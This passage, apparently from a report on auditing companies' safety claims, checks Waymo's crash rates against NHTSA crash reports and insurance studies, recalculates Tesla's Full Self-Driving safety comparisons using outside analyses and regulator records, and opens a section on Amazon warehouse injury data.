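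The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the six that did not average 25. This may be because open companies are more willing to take part. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions about things anyone can find, such as a change log or a downloadable model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six points on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore seem to be more open, but by much less than their total scores suggest. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from information that companies publish only when asked.

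Asking companies for information can therefore lead them to publish it. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, which scored a different set of companies, 8 of 13 earned the point for disclosing this, partly because some published new information in response to the index.

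Companies can also refuse to answer. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. The researchers still scored Anthropic and xAI, which wrote no report, but not Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which declined. They do not know whether the tougher questions drove companies away. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing is a reason to watch for this, because it shows that companies with good reputations can respond to closer scrutiny by saying less.

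## Waymo's crash figures checked against federal crash reports

In studies that score AI developers' documents, a developer earns a point for publishing a figure, whether or not the figure is right. A stricter test is possible for driverless taxis because anyone can download the crash reports behind Waymo's dashboard from NHTSA, although the mileage data come only from Waymo.

### Which crashes companies must report

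The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, which in May 2026 were 106 makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without the 30-second margin, a crash would go unreported if the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. However, the margin also means that some reports describe crashes in which a human was driving at the moment of impact.

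The duty to report starts when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The rules are stricter for automated driving than for driver assistance.

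| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | within five days | within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | no report | within five days |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | no report | by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | no report | by the 15th of the next month |
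| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | no report | no report |

The last row dates from the 2025 amendment. Before that, an operator of driverless cars had to report a crash with any damage at all. Even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. The amendment also replaced a one-day deadline for the worst crashes with the five-day one, and it freed companies from filing monthly reports when they had no crashes. Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* but objected that the new version did not meaningfully address under-reporting by companies.

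### What the order does not collect

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. They also do not report near misses. Counts of driver assistance crashes can make a carmaker look more dangerous just because its cars transmit data after a crash, since it will learn of more crashes than a carmaker that waits for owners to call.

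In April 2026 IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined the following month. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for finding safety defects, not a programme designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. NHTSA argued that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden, and that the agency can ask a company for mileage when it opens an investigation.

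NHTSA also turned down requests for independent verification, because checking reports first would delay them and it wants them while the evidence is fresh. It does search police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has used the last exception to redact crash reports.

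### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo offers four data files for download:

- its driverless miles in each city;
- a list of its crashes, each with its federal report number, date and place, and true-or-false flags for outcomes such as an injury or an airbag deployment;
- its crash counts set against the human benchmark, by city and type of crash;
- its own miles, human miles and human crashes for map squares of about half a square mile.

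Readers can use the report numbers to go through the list line by line. Report 30270-15474, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a June 2026 crash in Atlanta. A Waymo stopped on a narrow street to let a heavy truck pass, and the truck hit its rear left side. NHTSA's public version hides the day and the street names, but Waymo's own file includes the date and location.

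Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, counts the passenger vehicles in the remaining crashes, and divides by the miles people drove on the same roads. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because ride-hailing customers tend to travel in dense areas, where people crash more often.

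The final step adds back the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 raises the benchmark by about 47%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

Waymo also leaves a crash off its dashboard if its car was parked in a valid space or nothing touched it. Police data would not count those vehicles either, so leaving them out makes the comparison fairer. But if a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA even though the dashboard would not count it.

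### The newest figures

The table gives the results of Waymo's September 2026 release, which runs through June, for crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
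| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86. The human rate varies more than threefold, so most of the difference between a 65% reduction and a 90% one comes from the human benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Weighting by neighbourhood raised the injury benchmark by 29% when Waymo introduced it in 2024. If the effect is still the same size, removing both adjustments would leave a large reduction, about 66%. There are good reasons for both adjustments, and Waymo's files include comparisons without them.

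Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 183 crashes, against 1,024 for human drivers. The reduction is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. At intersections, it had 15 against 404 expected. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) misreported the 841 crashes as 841 people.

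For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes against 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, because a fleet with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance could have three by chance.

The count of serious injuries can also rise later. Waymo takes severity from police reports, which it obtains through public records requests, and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. In Los Angeles it counts no serious crashes through June 2026. Using federal data, the Los Angeles Times found that fewer than 1% of Waymo's 186 crashes in the county this year caused a suspected serious injury, which would be a single crash. That crash may have happened after June or with a safety driver aboard, or Waymo may still be waiting for the police report. A reader could use Waymo's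 report numbers to find out which.

In March, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 170 million miles, and in June, Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction over 220 million. But a cumulative figure changes slowly. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in the 51 million miles it added between April and June, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Readers can check for a recent decline in safety by subtracting one release's data from the next, because Waymo keeps links to its old files.

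### What Waymo has corrected

In its release notes, Waymo (2025) lists the changes it made between September 2024 and September 2025. The largest came in October 2024, after two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, reviewed the data and contacted the company. Waymo had been leaving out crashes in which someone claimed an injury of unknown severity. It added four such cases from earlier releases and a fifth after a revised report. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo's lane.

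All of these corrections counted against Waymo. But in the same release, Waymo introduced the weighting by neighbourhood, which helped its results far more than the added cases hurt them. The weighting raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag deployments, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injuries.

In January 2025 Waymo found that eight injury crashes in its downloadable list were flagged incorrectly. The rates on its website were correct, but anyone who had recalculated them from the list would have counted too few injuries. Waymo also made smaller fixes, such as correcting three dates.

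Waymo has also removed two measures. In June 2025 it took police-reported crashes off the web page, though it kept them in the files, because police records in California miss many crashes that only damage property. Three months later it said it would stop comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes involving any damage or injury. The amended federal order covers minor crashes in which a Waymo hits something but leaves out many in which something hits a Waymo, and no data on human drivers are collected that way. Waymo explained both removals, and the second followed from a change in the law, so they are less worrying than dropped measures on a safety dashboard usually are.

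### The insurance institute's recount

For a study published in July 2026, IIHS started from the federal reports instead of Waymo's page. It took the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed from 2021 to 2024, deleted hundreds of duplicates, and excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation. That left 736 crashes.

Most of these were too minor to compare with human crashes. Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes, for instance to protect their insurance premiums. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They decided that a crash with a deployed airbag would have been reported, but one in which someone complained of pain and then left the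 scene would not.

By that standard 22% of the crashes, or 159, were reportable. Waymo had 89 of them, and in 64 its car was driving without a human supervisor. The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, so the rate follows directly:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

IIHS found that Waymo's rate of 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate, so the human rate must be about 4.0 per million miles (1.28 ÷ 0.32). At that rate, human drivers would have had about 200 reportable crashes over the same 50 million miles.

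The typical chance variation in a count of random events is about the square root of the count, which is 8 here. Going twice that far in each direction gives a 95% range of 48 to 80 crashes, or a reduction of 60% to 76%, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Besides chance, the researchers' judgment of each crash could have introduced error. They dismissed 577 crashes, from all companies together, as too minor. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, another 136 of its driverless crashes, equal to nearly a quarter of those dismissed, would have to have been serious enough to report, which is hard to believe. The method may even be slightly unfair to Waymo, since it counts every crash that a reasonable person would report, and real drivers do not report them all.

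IIHS used a lower human benchmark than Waymo did. In 2024 Waymo put the human rate of police-reported crashes at 4.72 per million miles, or 5.77 after weighting by neighbourhood. Against that higher figure, the same 64 crashes would amount to a 78% reduction. The comparison is rough because the cities and years differ, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark changes the estimated reduction by about ten percentage points.

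IIHS found that Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited service in Austin in 2024, so the sample there was small. For example, if human drivers would have had 0.96 crashes over the same distance, a single Waymo crash would make its crash rate about 4% higher.

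San Francisco's result is harder to explain, because Waymo reports its best injury result there, 90% fewer. Unlike Waymo's injury figure, the IIHS measure includes crashes with only property damage. California's patchy police records would make human drivers look safer than they are on that measure, but Los Angeles has the same problem and its figure was 71%. Perhaps under-reporting is worse in San Francisco. Chance may also play a part, since the four cities had 64 crashes in total. If half of them happened in San Francisco, the range around 35% would be about 12% to 58%.

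IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two analyses use different periods and rules, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it is the best outside support for Waymo's main claim.

IIHS has some ties to Waymo. Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on its dashboard under the heading of research partners, and Eric Teoh, who led the study, co-wrote a checklist for such comparisons with Waymo researchers in 2024. IIHS still published the unflattering Austin and San Francisco figures, and the insurers that fund it lose money if they misjudge crash risk.

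### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a second benchmark that does not depend on police reports. Waymo cites a 2024 paper in the journal *Heliyon*, led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. As a rule of thumb, seeing no claims is consistent with an expected number of up to about three, so a true rate of up to 0.8 injury claims per million miles would fit the data.

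A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% against human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars, a common objection to such comparisons, explains very little of the difference.

These studies add a different source of data on human drivers, but Swiss Re worked on them with Waymo, so the team was not independent. Gode, Chen and Victor, three of the 2024 paper's six authors, also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers. Waymo says on its page that the later study is still under peer review.

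Other outside analyses depend even more on Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks analyzing data from nearly 100 million miles of driving. Work like his can catch calculation errors, but it relies on Waymo's published figures.

### What the critics say is missing

Waymo adjusts its human crash benchmark for unreported injuries using a national average. It concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily put a margin of error on the estimate. Its page also gives two figures for the share of property damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, although neither affects the injury results.

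The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That answer is fair for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data reflect mild weather and controlled conditions. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, whose team built a separate dashboard from government data, thinks autonomous vehicles are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are allowed to run them now. Waymo points out that its benchmark comes from the same places, so neither set of data includes snow. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a snowy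 city such as Minneapolis.

The same newspaper reported that Waymo's crashes per million miles had fallen from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six this year. Some of that drop may be due to the 2025 amendment, which removed many minor crashes from the federal data.

Waymos have been in too few fatal crashes to compare their rate with that of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times lists three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will make the comparison once it has driven far enough to detect a difference. Setting the benchmark in advance is good practice, though Waymo still decides when to publish the comparison. Until then, the best evidence on deaths is the combined figure for serious injuries and deaths.

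A driverless car can cause harm without crashing. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. The federal definition of a crash requires a physical impact, so the federal data and Waymo's rates both leave out such a delay, even if a patient dies because of it. Waymo does count collisions with its stopped cars.

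Waymo's dashboard also counts miles as safe when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) records that Waymo updated its entire fleet in November 2025 in a recall over how its cars behaved around school buses.

### What an outsider can verify

An outsider can confirm that each crash on Waymo's list exists in the federal data, look for federal reports that Waymo left out, and redo the calculations. Lee and Hesse's corrections came from this kind of checking. The human benchmark uses public police and mileage data, and a patient researcher can request the police reports behind the serious injuries. IIHS had to read the written accounts to judge severity, a method it considers increasingly unsustainable as the database grows.

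A minor crash that only Waymo's sensors recorded is much harder to check. Injury crashes are less of a worry because someone usually has a reason to complain, and NHTSA looks for such complaints.

Nobody outside Waymo can check its mileage from these files. A third party has audited how Waymo's remote staff assist its cars, but not its mileage. For Waymo to injure people as often as human drivers do, its true mileage would have to be about 49 million instead of the reported 271 million. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its injury rate would be 80% lower than that of human drivers instead of 82% lower. Waymo's releases are also consistent with one another, since the 51 million miles added between April and June average 3.9 million a week, close to the roughly 4 million it reported in March.

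IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Unlike Waymo, neither company published its driverless miles, so outsiders can't tell whether their cars crashed more or less often than human drivers do.

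## Tesla's Full Self-Driving figures recalculated by outsiders

Tesla publishes the distance its cars have driven, which Cruise and Zoox did not. Its safety page for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives billions of miles driven and an average distance between collisions. The page doesn't list those collisions, and Tesla redacts parts of the crash reports it files with NHTSA, so outsiders can't recount its crashes the way IIHS recounted Waymo's. But they can test Tesla's comparison with human drivers, because the company explains its method.

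### From ten times safer to seven, then nine

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said on an earnings call that FSD being "10x safer" would drive sales. According to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management in May (2026), the figure behind that claim also covered Autopilot, a simpler Tesla system meant for highways, where cars cover many miles and crash less often than in cities. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, which made the figure a better description of FSD, and lowered the claim to seven times safer.

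Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the revised page that month in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He lists its three main claims: seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, seven times fewer minor ones, and five times fewer collisions off the highway. A major collision sets off an airbag or another restraint. A minor one changes the car's speed by at least 5 miles per hour within 150 milliseconds.

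By October 27, 2026, the three claims were nine, seven and six. The table shows the figures for the latest twelve months in North America, which Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* took from the page that day.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
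| Tesla from before 2014, driven by hand, without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle | 660,164 (estimate) | 225,322 (estimate) |

Active safety features are aids such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Tesla reports 9.48 billion miles and 1,579 major collisions for FSD. That is about 6 million miles per major collision, which matches the rate Tesla published.

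### How Tesla estimates the average driver

For the bottom row, Tesla divides the miles that all US vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in a certain kind of crash. The crashes come from a federal sample of police-reported collisions in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla correctly counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. It says it rejected a broader federal sample because 71.7% of the crashes there in 2023 only damaged property, and a third database because it covers only deaths.

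These sources don't separate highway crashes from those on other roads as Tesla does, and they have no category equivalent to its minor collisions. Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars. Those cars have about three minor collisions for every major one, so Tesla assumes that the average American vehicle does too. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is therefore not based on any data about minor collisions in other companies' cars, and any error in the figure for major collisions carries over to it.

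Tesla defends the ratios by citing its fleet of more than three million cars, which operate in every state and cover over 30 billion manually driven miles a year. It also acknowledges that the federal sample is limited in size, that its fleet may differ from the national one, and that many crashes are never reported to police. The unreported crashes put Tesla at a disadvantage in the comparison, but probably only a slight one, because people are unlikely to hide a crash that requires a tow truck.

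### Matching airbags with airbags

A much larger fault in the comparison is that Tesla counts one of its own cars only if an airbag or other restraint deploys, but counts every vehicle in the federal sample. That sample covers crashes where at least one vehicle needed a tow, and many of them are too mild to trigger an airbag. A car that was driven away still counts against human drivers if the other car was towed.

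The same federal data include a count of crashes in which airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, a former NHTSA statistician, used it to redo the comparison for Reuters. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle, instead of ten times. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed.

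Benedetti corrected an older claim, but the error was in the US average, which Tesla still estimates from crashes that required a tow truck. If the correction is about the same size today, Tesla's current ratio of nine times the US average falls to a little under three. The average vehicle would then go roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes, close to what Tesla reports for its own cars when driven manually.

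Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer. One reason is that Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles are 12.8, and nearly all carmakers have added features such as automatic braking in the meantime. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters. Tesla acknowledges the age of the average vehicle on its page but doesn't correct for it.

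If age matters that much, manually driven Teslas should do better than the average vehicle, but they don't in the rough calculation above. Their airbags may deploy more readily than those of older cars. Or perhaps owners use FSD for the easy miles and drive the difficult ones themselves, which would make manual driving look worse than it is.

### FSD on against FSD off

Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. On its page, it defends the comparison between its own cars with and without FSD as the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because both sides use the same fleet and data pipeline. This is a good argument, as the comparison needs no tow-truck data and largely avoids the problem of age.

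It also produces a much smaller benefit. Koopman worked it out for the November 2025 page:

- against the US average, 8.9 million ÷ 1.5 million = 5.9 times as far between major collisions;
- against Tesla's own cars with active safety features, 8.9 million ÷ 5 million = 1.8 times as far.

These appear to be highway figures, since Koopman notes elsewhere that Tesla's US average was 1.5 million miles on highways and 505,000 on other roads. That would explain why the first result is not the advertised seven. On the October 2026 figures, which cover all roads, the gap between FSD and manual driving is about threefold.

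The remaining problems are about which crashes Tesla assigns to FSD and which miles people drive with it.

| Tesla's practice | Likely effect | What Tesla discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact; NHTSA's window is 30 seconds | Favours FSD, and moves some of its crashes to manual driving | The window, and its reason: drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over |
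| Relies on data that cars send automatically | Misses some of the worst crashes, which can destroy the transmitter | That damage and poor connections can prevent it from capturing events |
| Compares miles that drivers chose to drive on FSD with the rest | Probably favours FSD | Separate figures for highways and other roads, with unclear criteria |
| Gives no figures for deaths | Unknown | That cars do not record whether someone was hurt |
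| Counts crashes regardless of blame | Fair to both sides | The rule itself |

Tesla discloses most of these choices. Counting every crash regardless of blame is good practice because it keeps the company from excusing its own cars. Even the five-second window is better than counting only crashes with FSD still on.

The missing crashes are unlikely to account for the whole gap. At the manual rate, 9.48 billion miles would produce about 4,670 major collisions instead of 1,579. To account for that difference, Tesla would have to be missing roughly two FSD crashes for every one it counts. Lost transmissions also affect manually driven Teslas, so part of that error cancels out in the comparison between them and FSD. It doesn't cancel out in the comparison with the US average, which comes from police reports.

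Federal crash reports allow a rough check of Tesla's count. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, finds 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in NHTSA's data for January to September. That pace would give about 1,270 in a year, fewer than the 1,579 on Tesla's page. The counts aren't directly comparable, because Tesla's also includes crashes in Canada and Mexico and those that set off other restraints, while the federal one uses the longer window. Still, they give no sign that the page leaves out large numbers of crashes that Tesla reports to the government. The comparison can't show whether Tesla reports every crash, though. Koopman notes that NHTSA was investigating the company's crash reporting, and that in the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla denied having a crash report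 that its car had sent.

Road type explains some of the gap. Tesla's 2025 figures imply about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, and by Motorhead's reading of the October report, FSD drove 42% of its miles off the highway. Take the extreme case in which people drove every manual mile off the highway. With the highway rate set at 1, the manual rate would be 3, and the rate for FSD's mix of roads would be

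0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 3 = 1.84.

The mix of roads would then make manual driving look 1.6 times as dangerous, even if FSD made no difference. The real effect of the road mix must be smaller, so it can't account for a threefold gap.

But roads of the same type also differ in risk. In one Pennsylvania data set that Koopman cites, the death rate per mile on state highways with ordinary access was 6.5 times that on the state's turnpike, and nobody outside Tesla knows how it classifies such roads. FSD reportedly switches off in strong sun glare, when people also drive less safely. Research that Reuters cites found that drivers often avoid these systems in complicated traffic. The people who pay for FSD may also be more careful than other owners, or live where the roads are better.

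Koopman concludes that a fair comparison could show that FSD is more dangerous than driving by hand, "Or not." This may be too dismissive of the comparison within Tesla's fleet, where a threefold gap is hard to explain away. But the page can't show how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the drivers supervising it. Former Tesla employees who labelled video from the cars told Reuters that some drivers had taken over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos.

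Tesla has a figure that would help here, the number of miles between driver interventions. Two former employees described large screens in the company's Utah office that displayed it, and one said it went "up and down like the stock market". Tesla's safety page compares collisions instead, so customers can't see how often a driver had to step in. The usual excuse for not publishing a figure, that the company may never have measured it, doesn't apply.

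### What Tesla redacted from its crash reports

Koopman says that no other company redacts as much of its federal crash reports as Tesla.

The effect of the redactions is easiest to see in Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported that two of the 14 crashes had caused minor injuries and that the latest five had damaged property. Readers could not learn what had happened in the crashes because the written accounts were redacted.

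The accounts of Tesla's robotaxi crashes became readable in May 2026. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, a person was driving the car remotely in at least two of the crashes, which the crash counts had not suggested. In July 2025, a remote operator took over after the safety monitor in the car asked for help, then sped up and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers. Other accounts described clipped mirrors and a dog that ran into the road and survived.

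By November, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes, 24 of them in cars without a safety monitor. Remote operators were driving in five. In two of these, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written account showed that one was driving. With that account redacted, an analyst would have got the cause wrong. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

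Redactions continued after the May release. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần sau 2* describes NHTSA data from November 16 on eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat car. Four involved driverless cars in Austin and happened at under 5 miles per hour. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of which hit another vehicle at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla redacted the written accounts of all four supervised crashes as confidential business information.

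Two days later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported finding three more deadly crashes in the federal records. Their phrase "Autopilot or FSD" leaves unclear which system was on, and a reader who doesn't know that can't check a page that counts only FSD.

### A robotaxi report with no injuries

Tesla published its first safety report on its robotaxis in October 2026. According to the Russian-language article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), the cars had driven 5 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles, by October 18. Tesla reported no crashes with injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from local police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance. Local data is a closer match for the robotaxis' driving than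 a national average.

A count of zero leaves a lot of room for chance, as did the absence of injury claims in Waymo's first insurance study. The airbag result is consistent with a rate as high as three quarters of the human one. The injury result looks stronger, but Motorhead's count from the federal data includes a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. Tesla may have defined injuries more narrowly, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. One injury crash against nine expected would still be a good record. If Tesla listed its crashes with federal report numbers, as Waymo does, readers could quickly settle the matter.

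### The senators' letter and the American regulator

After the Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent NHTSA a letter on June 16 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They objected to the mismatched crashes, the age of the comparison vehicles, the five-second window and the lost data. They cited Reuters and Koopman for most of these objections, so the letter is not independent confirmation.

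They wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld details of such crashes as business secrets, and that this kept the public from learning key facts about its safety record. They asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details", an overstatement, since fields such as place, speed and severity remain public. Their better point was that NHTSA's chief counsel rules on confidentiality claims, so the agency seems able to reject Tesla's.

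They also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the claims that Full Self-Driving is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the underlying data. They wanted answers by July 6. NHTSA does not appear to have published a reply.

It had earlier referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and had brought no action against Tesla, though a California judge had found the company's marketing of Autopilot deceptive in December 2025. NHTSA had four investigations into FSD and Autopilot open at the time, including one into cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Those investigations concern defects, not the accuracy of published safety figures.

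### The same figures in Europe

European regulators must approve driver assistance systems, including Tesla's FSD, before drivers can use them. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first to review FSD. In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, a Reuters report based on public records and carried by CNA.

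RDW approved the system in April 2026 after 18 months of testing. It told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests, but would not say whether it had assessed the American figures. Soon after the approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides with the sevenfold claim. The slides also included a claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, which is based on the assumption that every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla at least seven times safer. Anders Eriksson of the Swedish Transport Agency declined to comment on the data but said regulators there "look beyond headline figures".

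Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration told Tesla enthusiasts who had written to him that Tesla's figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official statistics. A Greek regulator, however, cited data from across the Atlantic showing a very significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), another Reuters report, published by Claims Journal, describes European evidence that Tesla also prepared. The company compared FSD cars driven by its own professional drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to show anything about crashes. At the North American rate for manual driving, 0.1 major collisions would be expected in 200,000 miles. Tesla instead measured behaviour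 such as hard braking, honking and how often drivers signalled. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that some of these measures are poor indicators of danger and that the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents deaths.

RDW's independence is harder to judge. The emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla tried, with some success, to make the Dutch review less intensive and to set its methods. RDW says such contact is routine. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file used for the approval sealed, so outsiders can't check RDW's tests either.

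In June the Dutch reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) using Full Self-Driving (FSD) "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. At Tesla's own North American rate for FSD, the cars would be expected to have had two or three major collisions over that distance, and the chance of none would be only about one in twelve. Dutch roads may be safer, or the word "relevant" may exclude some crashes.

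European regulators raised concerns that a collision average can't resolve. Emails described in Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* mention speeding, icy roads and drivers getting around the checks on phone use. Germany secured a cut in how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system, from up to 50% to 10%, and said it would support approval. France said it would not authorise the system in its present form.

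The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, says EU member states may vote on December 15. Approval needs 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population. If they reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with every national approval that relies on it.

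## Warehouse and humanoid robots: company claims against injury records

Federal data on Waymo's and Tesla's crashes omit the miles driven, but federal warehouse data include both injuries and hours worked, the figures needed to calculate an injury rate. Any US warehouse with 20 or more employees must send a summary of these figures each year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, which publishes the summaries for each site. Amazon, which has deployed more than a million robots, also publishes its own safety reports, so readers can compare them with OSHA's data.

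Employers must record an injury if it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their usual job. Recorded injuries include lost-time cases, in which the worker stays home, and light-duty cases, in which the worker comes in but does easier work. The injury rate is the number of recorded cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. In 2024 Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites recorded 39,062 cases among the equivalent of 649,293 full-time workers, a rate of 6.0.

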